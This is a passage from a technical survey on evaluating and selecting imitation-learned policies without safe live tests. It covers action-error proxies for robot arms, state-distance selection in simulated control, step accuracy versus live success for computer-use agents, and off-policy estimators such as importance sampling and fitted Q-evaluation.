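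A reasonable way to set the remaining values is to tune them on other tasks, where rollouts are easy and safe to run, and then keep them fixed. The results for *k* suggest that this will sometimes work poorly. RACE bases its threshold on only a handful of recorded actions when it uses too few neighbours, and when it uses too many, some of them come from situations that call for a different action. The right number depends on how densely the recordings cover the task, which varies between data sets.

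### What these scores cannot detect

The two policies described earlier both have a 1% error rate, but one recovers at once and the other never does. No formula applied to recorded observations can tell them apart. RACE effectively assumes that a policy never recovers from a large deviation. That is reasonable for a dropped egg, but it underrates a policy that would pick up a dropped ball and carry on.

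Small deviations also don't guarantee safety. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that differences between successful actions are only a proxy for how far a candidate can deviate without failing. Suppose half the demonstrators steered the arm to the left of an obstacle and half to the right. Their actions differ widely, so unless *q* is low, RACE sets a wide threshold, and a policy that steers straight into the obstacle can fall within it. The off-manifold norm has the same problem, because going straight ahead is a combination of going left and going right. Such separate groups of actions may be uncommon in current benchmarks. Pan and colleagues looked for them in policies trained on three simulated tasks, at moments when several actions seemed equally good, and found none.

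Good strategies that nobody recorded cause the opposite error. If every demonstrator picked up a mug by its rim, a policy that reliably uses the handle will look bad on all three scores. More varied references can help. When Kim and colleagues added successful rollouts of the final policy to the demonstrations for the apple task, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but collecting those rollouts required running a policy on the real robot.

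These scores also miss failures that occur only outside the demonstrations, such as Cowling's arm never leaving its rest pose. Pan and colleagues scored policies in states outside the demonstrations, but they needed a simulator to reach those states.

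## Simulated control: tuning 10,000 agents without seeing the reward

An unscored rollout still shows where a policy goes after it leaves the expert's path. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested whether someone who can run the candidate policies, but has no reward or success label, can still pick a good one. They used simulated tasks that have a reward, but hid it from the selection methods so that they could check each choice against it afterwards.

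*Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training, such as network size or learning rate. Imitation researchers commonly try many settings and keep the one whose policy earns the most reward. Hussenot and colleagues object that people usually turn to imitation because they cannot write down a reward for the task. Anyone who had a reward could use it for *reinforcement learning*, which improves a policy by trial and error.

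### A hundred simulated practitioners

Five of the nine tasks come from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, where simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, have to move forward. The other four come from Adroit, where a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen to a given angle or moves an object to a target (the "relocate" task). Each locomotion task had 11 training demonstrations and each hand task had 20, with five more held out.

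Hussenot and colleagues compared three algorithms. Behaviour cloning learns from the recordings alone. *Adversarial imitation learning* trains a classifier to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. *Primal Wasserstein imitation learning*, or PWIL, rewards the policy for staying close to the expert's states and actions. The last two learn by acting in the simulator, and each training run took a million steps.

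For every algorithm and task, the researchers trained policies with 100 settings for each of five random seeds, which makes 13,500 training runs. They then simulated a practitioner who can try only 25 settings. The practitioner draws 25 at random, compares the final policies using a substitute for the reward, called a *proxy*, and keeps the policy that scores best on it. The researchers repeated this 20 times per seed, giving 100 simulated practitioners for each proxy. The results are scaled so that 0 is the reward of a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator's average reward.

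### Four substitutes for the reward

*Action error*, here squared, needs only the recordings. The other three proxies require rollouts.

*State distance* compares the states that the policy visits with those in the demonstrations. It is a Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the policy's states are piles of earth and the expert's states are holes of the same total size, the distance is the least work that fills the holes. With *n* states on each side, this means pairing every policy state *s*_*i* with a different expert state *e*_*p*(*i*) so that the average gap is as small as possible:

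*W* = min over pairings *p* of (1/*n*) Σ ‖*s*_*i* − *e*_*p*(*i*)‖.

For example, suppose the expert moves along a track and is recorded at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. On a line, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches the positions in order of size.

| Policy | Positions visited | State distance | Average distance to the nearest expert position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short | 1, 2, 3, 3 | (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
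| Starts too far along | 2, 3, 4, 5 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 | 0.25 |
| Never starts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Goes backwards | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

State distance gives the worst score to the policy that never starts, a failure that action error did not detect at all on Cowling's ball-picking arm. But state distance ignores the order of the states, so a policy that goes through them backwards gets a perfect score. In the simulated tasks, the state includes velocities as well as positions, so that policy would no longer score perfectly.

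*Random network distillation* behaves more like the last column. It trains a network to reproduce, on the expert's states, the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, so a large error during a rollout means the policy has gone somewhere the expert did not. A policy can avoid such errors by staying in one familiar place. Hussenot's thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), tested a version of PWIL that rewarded closeness to any expert state without requiring the policy to visit them all, and performance fell sharply on three locomotion tasks.

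The last proxy is the *learned return*, the total reward a policy earns under the reward function that adversarial imitation or PWIL built during training. It can't be used for behaviour cloning, which doesn't build a reward function.

### What selected well

State distance was the best proxy for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings produced policies about as good as the demonstrator, on average, in both groups of tasks.

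Choosing agents by action error did worse, though for some combinations of algorithm and task the chosen agents still earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward. Computing the error on held-out demonstrations instead of training demonstrations made little difference. Action error also favoured behaviour cloning, which minimises that same error, even where another algorithm produced much better policies. It is therefore as unreliable for comparing algorithms here as it was for comparing policy families on the ball-picking arm.

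Random network distillation selected good agents in locomotion but not on the hand tasks, perhaps because their starting positions vary more. Selecting by learned return usually worked less well than selecting by action error. In adversarial imitation, the reward function keeps changing as the classifier learns, so returns from different runs are not on the same scale. PWIL must pair each state with an expert state before the rest of the rollout is known, so the total distance it computes can exceed the true distance. Hussenot's thesis has a three-state example where this pairing totals 7 and the best pairing totals 5.

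On the hand tasks, each algorithm on its own did far worse when its settings were chosen with a proxy instead of the true reward. Hussenot and colleagues call this loss a "big gap". Using state distance to choose the algorithm as well as its settings recovered much of the loss, because when one algorithm failed on a task, another often worked. An average near the demonstrator's level can still hide a failure on one task. With settings chosen using the true reward, behaviour cloning averaged 1.02 on the hand tasks, but it scored 1.24 for hammering and 0.73 for relocating an object.

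State distance was also useful for early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one. Choosing a checkpoint this way almost always improved the result unless the policy had already nearly mastered the task. PWIL gained most on the hand tasks.

These results may not hold as well elsewhere. State distance also ranked policies best in a separate test, but Hussenot and colleagues had first balanced the candidates so that their rewards were evenly spread from bad to good, which makes them easier to rank. The simulator reports the exact state, while a real robot may have only camera images, which someone must first turn into numbers whose distances reflect real differences in state.

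Distances between states can mislead even when the states are exact. Hussenot and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to have the same spread. When Hussenot left out a similar rescaling in PWIL, performance dropped on all but one of the locomotion tasks tested. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that a state can be close to the expert's in a straight line but still be a dead end, for example when a wall separates the two. They use recordings of random movement to learn a representation in which distance reflects how easily one state leads to another. They also compare pairs of consecutive states, which would detect the policy that goes backwards. But they use the distance to train policies, not to choose among finished ones, and their training still requires interaction with the environment.

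### Borrowing settings from another task

A practitioner can also choose settings on a task where the reward is known and reuse them on a new task. Hussenot and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks. The table shows their average results on the same scale, from 0 (random) to 1 (demonstrator).

| Algorithm | New task | Settings chosen on the new task itself | On another task in the same group | On a task in the other group |
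|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Hand | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour cloning | Locomotion | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial imitation | Hand | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial imitation | Locomotion | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| PWIL | Hand | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| PWIL | Locomotion | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Borrowing always cost something, and the likeness of the tasks was a poor guide to how much. In three of the six rows, settings from the other group did slightly better than settings from the same group. Behaviour cloning's settings carried over well from locomotion to the hand but badly in the other direction. (The paper's text states the reverse, but its own numbers show this.)

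The difficulty of the source task may matter more. Relocating an object was the hardest hand task, and settings chosen on it transferred best to the other three hand tasks in seven of nine comparisons. Adversarial imitation scored only 0.08 on the door task with settings that worked well on the hopper. This pattern is visible only in hindsight, so it suggests where to tune but is untested as a rule.

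Choosing settings by their average reward on several source tasks worked better than choosing them by reward on one. But settings chosen on all the other tasks in a group still did worse than settings chosen by state distance on the new task. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that the tasks may need different settings, or that the same settings may give different results each time.

The figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic for anyone who cannot run the policies. Hussenot and colleagues reused the settings but decided when to stop training by measuring state distance on the new task, which requires rollouts. Reusing the stopping time as well almost always gave worse results than training to the end.

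### Why results tuned on the true reward are too high

Researchers who tune on the true reward report the best of many attempts, but a practitioner without the reward cannot tell which attempt that is. Suppose an algorithm's scores across settings are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 25 settings will score about two standard deviations above the mean, or about 100. A steadier algorithm might have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, so its best of 25 would score only about 85 even though its average is higher.

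| How the practitioner picks from 25 settings | Sensitive algorithm | Steady algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| By the true reward | 99 | 85 |
| By a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| By a worthless proxy | 60 | 75 |

Researchers who tune on reward would recommend the algorithm that is sensitive to its settings, but someone with only a weak proxy should prefer the steadier one. On the door task, for example, behaviour cloning scored 1.05 and adversarial imitation 1.04 with settings chosen by that task's reward. With settings borrowed from each of the other eight tasks in turn, behaviour cloning averaged 1.01 and adversarial imitation 0.50.

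Policies tuned on reward can beat the expert they imitate, as behaviour cloning did on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues regard this as an artefact of selecting by reward, since the algorithms are designed only to match the expert.

The practice has continued. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021), which became a chapter of Hussenot's thesis, tried 1,000 configurations per task and chose its imitation settings by success rate. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) scored each setting by its highest average reward across ten evaluations during training, each with ten rollouts. Taking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. A policy with a true success rate of 50% throughout training would, on average, score about 74% in the best of ten such evaluations.

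*Offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recordings that include rewards, has a similar problem. It is meant to avoid live interaction, but *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that in many papers, researchers tune their settings with extensive live evaluation that they do not document. Published scores therefore partly reflect how much tuning each team did.

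### No reward or no rollouts

Hussenot and colleagues argue that selection should happen under the same restrictions as the method's intended use. Their setting allows interaction but lacks the reward, the reverse of offline reinforcement learning. Someone choosing an imitation-learned policy where live tests are too dangerous often has neither rewards nor interaction.

| | Rollouts allowed | Rollouts barred |
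|---|---|---|
| **Reward available** | Measure performance directly | Estimate return from recorded rewards |
| **Reward missing** | State distance, random network distillation, learned return | Action error and its refinements, borrowed settings |

State distance is therefore no solution to the problem of dangerous live tests. To compute it, Hussenot and colleagues ran each policy ten times, so one practitioner comparing 25 final policies needs 250 rollouts. With early stopping, there are 20 checkpoints per run and the total is 5,000. A car that leaves the road is just as dangerous when nobody records a reward. (A simulator or learned model could supply imagined rollouts instead, if it is accurate enough.)

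When rollouts are safe, it is often simpler for a person to count successes, since they can usually see whether the ball is in the basket. State distance is most useful when success is hard to define or laborious to judge, as when a humanoid must run the way the demonstrator did.

Methods for offline reinforcement learning don't solve this problem for imitation learning either, because they start from data with a reward at every step, which expert demonstrations usually lack. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, presents a way to choose settings from recorded data alone. On four tasks, two in locomotion and two with the Adroit hand, a method that tuned by live trial needed 5,000 to 36,000 additional samples to match it.

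Of the proxies Hussenot and colleagues tested, only action error can be computed without a reward or rollouts. Reusing settings from another task requires no rollouts on the new task if the policy is behaviour-cloned and trained to the end. The other two algorithms require the simulator or the real robot even for training.

More recently, *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) used held-out error for a related choice, which demonstrations to train on. It estimated how much each recording in a large, mixed collection would help a robot arm with a new task, first using success rates from rollouts and then using the cloning loss on a few held-out demonstrations. On a simulated task of moving an object past a wall, a policy trained on the best tenth of the data by held-out loss succeeded almost as often as one trained on data chosen with rollouts, and about seven times as often as one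 trained on all the data.

Choosing training data in this experiment was an easier test for held-out loss than choosing a policy. The collection mixed expert demonstrations with poor ones, so their quality differed widely, and this version of the method averaged over many training runs. Dass and colleagues describe validation loss as a noisy predictor of performance. Their result supports using it to choose training data.

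## Computer-use agents: matching recorded clicks against finishing live tasks

*Computer-use agents*, programs that click and type on a screen, choose from a limited set of actions, so an evaluator can count how often an agent makes the same choice as the person in a recording. The agents are usually vision-language models. At each step the model receives the task, a screenshot and a list of the actions so far, then writes its next action as text, such as click(6) to press the button numbered 6. Imitation training minimises the log loss on the text of the person's action. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way on 213,000 recorded steps. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on similar recordings, with a reward for each matching action.

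Live tests are risky because the agent acts with its user's permissions. On a real account it can buy the wrong item, send an unfinished message or delete files. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on live websites but excluded tasks that needed a login. A person also checked every action before it ran, to prevent orders and changes to user profiles. The live results therefore leave out many of the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

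### 90% of steps, 35% of tasks

The usual offline score is *step accuracy*. The evaluator shows the agent each screen from a person's recorded session, along with that person's earlier actions, and checks whether the agent's next action matches the person's. In Mind2Web, which has over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, the agent must choose the right element on the page and the right operation, including any text. For AndroidControl, which has about 15,000 phone tasks, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) accepts a click inside the target's outline, typed text that matches, or a scroll in the right direction.

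If an agent matches each step of a ten-step task with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it matches all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks, which raises the share of tasks matched in full. An agent that matches every step in half of its tasks and 80% of steps in the other half also has a step accuracy of 90%, but it fully matches (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or 55%, of the tasks. Counting fully matched tasks directly is therefore better than multiplying step accuracies.

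Errors in the recordings also lower the score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, found wrong action types or click positions in roughly 20% of AndroidControl. If these errors are independent, a flawless agent would match every step in about 29% of tasks of average length (5.5 steps). Yang and colleagues corrected the labels before using the data for evaluation.

### Other routes and unfamiliar screens

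An agent's live success rate can be higher than the share of tasks on which it matches every recorded action. If the person found a product through a menu and the agent uses the search box, the agent's action counts as a mismatch, but it still finds the product. An agent may also recover from a mistake. Zheng and colleagues describe one that noticed it had entered a phone number in the wrong format and proposed a correction. But live success can be lower than the offline score suggests, because one wrong click may open a screen that no recording contains, and errors then compound.

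Yang and colleagues express these effects in a lower bound on the success rate *J*:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − η).

*H* is the maximum number of steps, *M* is the step accuracy, and η is the average probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. *C* measures coverage, as in the bound by Spencer and colleagues. The agent reaches no screen more than *C* times as often as the recordings do. The bound assumes that the agent reaches only screens the recordings cover, and that every failed attempt includes at least one invalid action.

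With ten steps, 90% step accuracy and *C* = 1, the bound is zero if every mismatch is a mistake. If half the mismatches are valid alternatives, the bound rises to 50%. If the agent also visits some screens twice as often as the person did, so that *C* = 2, the bound falls back to zero. An evaluator with only the recordings can measure *M* but not η or *C*.

More recordings can reduce the first problem. *MobiBench* (2025) accepts several valid actions at each step. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a task into a graph, and an agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final screen. Neither approach can show what happens after an action that nobody recorded.

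### The same agents offline and live

Zheng and colleagues compared offline and live results on 90 Mind2Web tasks, after updating old dates and replacing tasks that no longer worked. One agent, the language model FLAN-T5-XL, was trained on Mind2Web demonstrations. The other two were only prompted. GPT-4 worked from the page's code, and SeeAct gave screenshots to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

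| Agent | Trained on web demonstrations | All steps match | At most one mismatch | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | Yes | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 | No | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | No | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |

Selecting by either offline score, or by step accuracy, would pick FLAN-T5-XL, with a selection regret of 29 points. The imitation-trained agent may have scored higher offline because it learned the annotators' habits, which produce matches but don't necessarily help finish a task. This result is a strong reason not to compare imitation-trained agents with prompted ones by step accuracy, but it provides little evidence about choosing between two imitation-trained agents.

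Yang and colleagues provide such a comparison. They trained four GUI-Libra agents by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on recorded steps. The number in each agent's name is its size in billions of parameters. For the web, they used *Online-Mind2Web*, a live benchmark that *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced because saved copies of pages are inevitably incomplete. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which reports results for prompted agents on this benchmark, says it has 300 tasks on 136 websites. For phones, they used AndroidWorld, which runs working apps on an emulated phone. This is a surrogate environment, so testing in it is not strictly live.

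| Agent | Mind2Web step accuracy | Online-Mind2Web success | AndroidControl step accuracy | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7% | 21.3% | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 46.5% | 25.5% | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 50.0% | 25.7% | 62.3% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% | 64.3% | 42.6% |

Ranking the four agents by step accuracy gives the right order in both settings, apart from a tie. But the agents share a training method and differ in size and starting model, which makes them easier to rank. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose model without this training, had higher step accuracy on Mind2Web than GUI-Libra-3B (44.9%) but a lower live success rate (13.5%).

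The live figures are uncertain because they average the results of two AI judges, one of which put GUI-Libra-8B's success rate at 19.3% and the other at 36.7%. The stricter judge gave the 4B agent a slightly higher success rate than the 8B agent.

### Keeping the agent's own history

In a standard offline test, the agent sees a history of the person's actions, but in live use it sees its own earlier outputs. This matters when a task requires memory. For example, an agent copying transactions from a picture of a receipt into another app can't see the receipt while it types, so it may rely on notes it wrote earlier. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a *semi-online* score that keeps these notes in the history.

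1. Give the agent the task and the first recorded screen.
2. If its action matches the recorded one, add the agent's own action and reasoning to the history and show the next recorded screen.
3. Stop at the first mismatch.
4. If the agent completes *s*_*i* of the *t*_*i* steps in task *i*, its progress on that task is *s*_*i*/*t*_*i*. Average this over all tasks, and average the result with the share of tasks in which *s*_*i* = *t*_*i*.

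An agent that makes its only mistake at step 2 of a ten-step task has a step accuracy of 90% but a progress of 10%. If the mistake comes at step 7, progress is 60%.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B had similar step accuracies on AndroidControl (69.2% and 68.2%), but their success rates on AndroidWorld were 16.4% and 34.0%. Semi-online scoring also put UI-S1-7B ahead, with 16.3% of tasks fully matched against 10.6% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

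Lu and colleagues report that a linear fit to the semi-online scores explains 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success (*R*² = 0.934), compared with 47% for step accuracy. Their tables show a smaller advantage. Across the nine agents for which they list all three results, the semi-online score explains 71% and step accuracy 50%, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.67, so the published 93% may come from a different selection of agents. Most of the agreement between the semi-online score and success comes from the three strongest agents. Among the other six, the rank correlation is only 0.09. Two of the three strongest agents had also trained on semi-online runs much like the ones the score uses, so the score may favour them.

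The semi-online score still takes every screen from the recording and counts only the recorded action as correct at each step, so it gives no credit for another valid route or for recovering from a mistake. The same limitation affects training. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on replayed recordings did not improve on the imitation-trained starting model, while the same algorithm on real phones raised success to 82.0%.

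In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of click matching that continues after a mismatch, replacing the agent's action with the person's in the history. They compared its scores with AndroidWorld success for three general models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and three specialised agents (UI-Venus-72B, GUI-Owl-7B and GUI-Owl-32B). Training methods vary across these six models, so the comparison does not isolate imitation learning.

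The score proposed by Qu and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.77 with success on live tasks, compared with 0.66 for ordinary step accuracy. That difference comes entirely from two adjacent models swapping ranks. Both scores would select UI-Venus-72B, which succeeded on 65.9% of tasks, about one percentage point below the best model. Qu and colleagues say their score does not replace full online evaluation.

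### Choosing among versions of one agent

Yang and colleagues also tested several versions of a 3B agent before any reinforcement learning, so their results are the most direct evidence here about pure imitation. The versions differ in whether the agent writes out its reasoning before acting and in how much weight training gives the action text.

| Imitation-only version | AndroidControl step accuracy | AndroidWorld success |
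|---|---|---|
| Trained with reasoning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Trained with and without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Same, with extra weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Same as the row above, run without reasoning | 42.7% | 8.7% |
| Extra weight on actions, trained and run without reasoning | 40.2% | 5.2% |

The version with the highest step accuracy ties for the lowest success rate, and the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.10. The top three step accuracies are too close to distinguish on a test of 398 samples, so an evaluator would choose almost at random among versions whose success rates range from 5% to 13%.

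Step accuracy predicted success better for checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage. In some runs, Yang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point (*KL regularisation*). The rank correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld results was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. They attribute the difference to the terms in their bound, since a policy that stays near the demonstrations is less likely to reach unfamiliar screens or switch to other valid actions.

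The 0.83 may overstate how useful step accuracy is for choosing a checkpoint within one training run, because Yang and colleagues pooled 3B and 7B agents at different stages of training. A larger model or longer training can raise both scores. The number of demonstrations had a similar effect in Cowling's study of a robot arm.

### Working copies of websites

On a sandboxed website, an agent can place orders and delete posts without real consequences, and the evaluator can reset the site afterwards. WebArena provides sandboxed sites, including a shop and a discussion forum. The agent can also take alternative routes through these sites and recover from mistakes.

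The newest evidence, from Gan and colleagues in October 2026, covers imitation-trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Across Mind2Web's three test sets, step accuracy was 41 to 46% for the 4B model and 45 to 50% for the 8B model. On 174 WebArena tasks, they succeeded 12.5% and 13.6% of the time. These are small open models, so the low rates do not reflect the best current agents. The 4B model succeeded on 34.8% of tasks that followed a template from its WebArena training data, such as adding a product to a wish list, but on only 4.2% of the others. A sandbox whose tasks resemble an agent's training data can therefore make the agent look much better than it is.

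Gan and colleagues also tried other ways of training the models and reading actions from them. Across eight combinations of model and method, average Mind2Web step accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.79 with WebArena success, and the same combination ranks first on both. This is weak evidence that step accuracy predicts task success, because the eight success rates fall within 3.5 points of each other and each is uncertain by more than a point. The models received extra training on WebArena recordings before they were tested there, so the two scores do not describe exactly the same policies.

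Yang and colleagues report results for seven agents trained at least partly by imitation, four GUI-Libra models and three ScaleCUA models, on both WebArena-Lite-v2, which runs on local copies of websites, and Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.82, and GUI-Libra-8B comes first on both. But ScaleCUA-32B scores higher than GUI-Libra-7B in the sandbox (24.0% to 22.6%) and lower on live sites (23.5% to 25.5%). The tasks also differ between the benchmarks, so small reversals like this one may not be due to the sandbox itself.

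Sandboxes lack some of the difficulties of real accounts, such as apps that change without warning. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) therefore adds tests on real phones to its sandbox tests, with five AI judges voting on each run. It excludes failures caused by the environment from the success rate and reports them separately. This makes it easier to compare agents fairly, but the rate is higher than a user would experience if the same failures occurred in everyday use.

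## Estimating return from other policies' data: control benchmarks and Atari games

Step accuracy counts a click as correct if it matches what a person did. If the log also records how each run turned out, an evaluator can estimate how well a candidate would have done, regardless of how closely it copies the person. Off-policy estimators do this by correcting for the difference between the candidate and the policy that produced the outcomes.

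### Reweighting recorded runs

Suppose a log holds *n* runs. At each step *t* the behaviour policy μ saw a situation *s*_*t*, chose an action *a*_*t* and received a reward *r*_*t*. The return *G* of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Importance sampling* weights run *i* by how much likelier the target policy π was to choose its actions than the behaviour policy was:

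*W*_*i* = product over *t* of π(*a*_*t* ∣ *s*_*t*) / μ(*a*_*t* ∣ *s*_*t*).

A run counts double if the target policy was twice as likely as the policy that collected the data to choose the run's actions, and it gets zero weight if it contains an action the target policy would never choose. The evaluator needs no model of the environment, because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so its transition probabilities cancel when the run's probabilities under the two policies are divided.

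| Version | Estimate of the target policy's return |
|---|---|
| Trajectory-wise | (1/*n*) Σ_*i* *W*_*i* *G*_*i* |
| Per-step | (1/*n*) Σ_*i* Σ_*t* γ^*t* *W*_*i*,*t* *r*_*i*,*t*, where *W*_*i*,*t* multiplies only the ratios up to step *t* |
| Weighted | Σ_*i* *W*_*i* *G*_*i* / Σ_*i* *W*_*i* |

The trajectory-wise estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over all the logs the behaviour policy μ might have produced, provided μ sometimes takes every action that π would take. The per-step version is also unbiased and usually varies less, because a reward at step 3 cannot depend on an action at step 30. The weighted version is slightly biased in small logs, but it always stays within the range of the recorded returns.

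A log of 1,000 runs may contain far less information than 1,000 rollouts of the target policy would. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, (Σ *W*_*i*)² / Σ *W*_*i*². It equals *n* if all the weights are equal, and falls to about 1 if one run has nearly all the weight.

### Five demonstrations out of a thousand

If a target policy always chooses the same action in a given situation, a demonstration counts only if the expert chose the policy's action at every step. With an expert who chooses that action 90% of the time, about 0.5% of 50-step demonstrations count (0.9⁵⁰).

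| Steps in the task | Demonstrations that match throughout | Expected number out of 1,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 349 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 37,600 |

The matching runs all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is their number, about five. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every matching run succeeded. The trajectory-wise estimate is then 0.78 if four runs match, 0.97 if five do and 1.36 if seven do, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.44. Anyone who compares dozens of candidates this way will tend to pick one whose estimate is high by luck.

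Weighted importance sampling fixes the scale, since it reports the share of matching runs that succeeded. But five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate of 55%. Matching the precision of 100 live tests would take about 19,400 demonstrations. (Statisticians can turn such weights into a guaranteed lower bound on performance, but with so few effective runs the bound would be very loose.)

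The per-step version helps if rewards arrive throughout the task, because 349 demonstrations still match after ten steps. It does not help if the only reward comes at the end. If the target policy chose actions with the same probabilities as the expert, every run would have a weight of 1 and all 1,000 would count. Importance sampling therefore works best for candidates that behave almost exactly like the demonstrator, whose performance is already recorded.

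### Predicting return instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) learns to predict returns instead of multiplying ratios. It fits a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the target policy.

1. Start with any function *Q*, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded step, compute *y* = *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)). This is the recorded reward plus the current prediction for what the target policy would do in the next situation *s*′.
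3. Refit *Q* by minimising the average of (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*)².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average *Q*(*s*₀, π(*s*₀)) over the recorded starting situations *s*₀.

FQE can combine pieces of different runs. In the 50-step example, the expert did what the target policy would do at about 45 steps of each demonstration, and FQE can use all of these even if the other five are not useful. Its weak point is step 2. If the target policy would take an action that nobody took in that situation, the network has to extrapolate the value of *Q*, and repeated refitting carries any error back to earlier steps of the run.

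The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a fitted *Q* and uses importance weights to correct it. Let ρ_*t* be the ratio π/μ at step *t*, and *V*(*s*) the average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the target policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of each run, where *D* is zero,

*D*_*t* = *V*(*s*_*t*) + ρ_*t* (*r*_*t* + γ*D*_*t*+1 − *Q*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*)).

The estimate is the average of *D*₀ over the runs. The bracket is the difference between the record and the prediction, so if *Q* is accurate, the brackets are small and large weights do little harm. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2024) notes that in one-step problems the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are correct. If *Q* is poor and the task is long, the products of ratios in the later corrections can again have a large effect on the estimate.

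*Density-ratio methods* weight single steps instead of whole runs. They estimate *w*(*s*, *a*), which is how often the target policy would be in situation *s* and take action *a*, divided by how often that pair appears in the log. The policy's return is then the average of *w*(*s*, *a*)·*r* over the log, divided by 1 − γ (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*).

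Suppose that in the 50-step example each deviation by the expert affects only one step. Both policies then visit the same situations equally often, *w* is 1/0.9 wherever the expert agreed with the target policy, and 90% of the recorded steps can be used. Finding *w* is difficult because it can't be read directly from the log. These methods solve for it using a balance condition, which requires that how often the target policy is in a situation equals how often it starts there plus how often it arrives from elsewhere.

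### What demonstrations leave out

For human demonstrations, evaluators usually estimate the demonstrator's policy μ by behaviour cloning, which causes a problem when the candidates are also clones. If the evaluator uses one clone in place of μ and then evaluates that same clone, every importance ratio is 1, and the estimated return is just the demonstrator's average return.

Small errors in μ also multiply across steps. If the expert agrees with the target policy 90% of the time but the estimate is 85%, each 50-step weight is too large by a factor of (0.9/0.85)⁵⁰, or about 17. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that is the same for every run, but not one that varies between runs. If the expert reacted to something the log omits, as a doctor may, even a perfect fit to the log gives the wrong probabilities.

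A robot policy's commands almost never match the demonstrator's exactly, which further complicates the estimate. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) had to add a little random noise to every deterministic target policy before computing weights.

Missing rewards are easier to fill in, because a person can watch each recording and mark whether the task succeeded. These labels are enough to estimate a success rate, but they put the only reward at the end, where the weights are most extreme.

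Labels don't help if every label is the same. When all the demonstrations succeed, weighted importance sampling gives a 100% success rate to any candidate that matches at least one of them. FQE has the same problem because, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at the end of each run, the function *Q* = 1 everywhere satisfies the equation in step 2 for any target policy. With a smaller γ, the predictions vary mostly with how soon the task ends.

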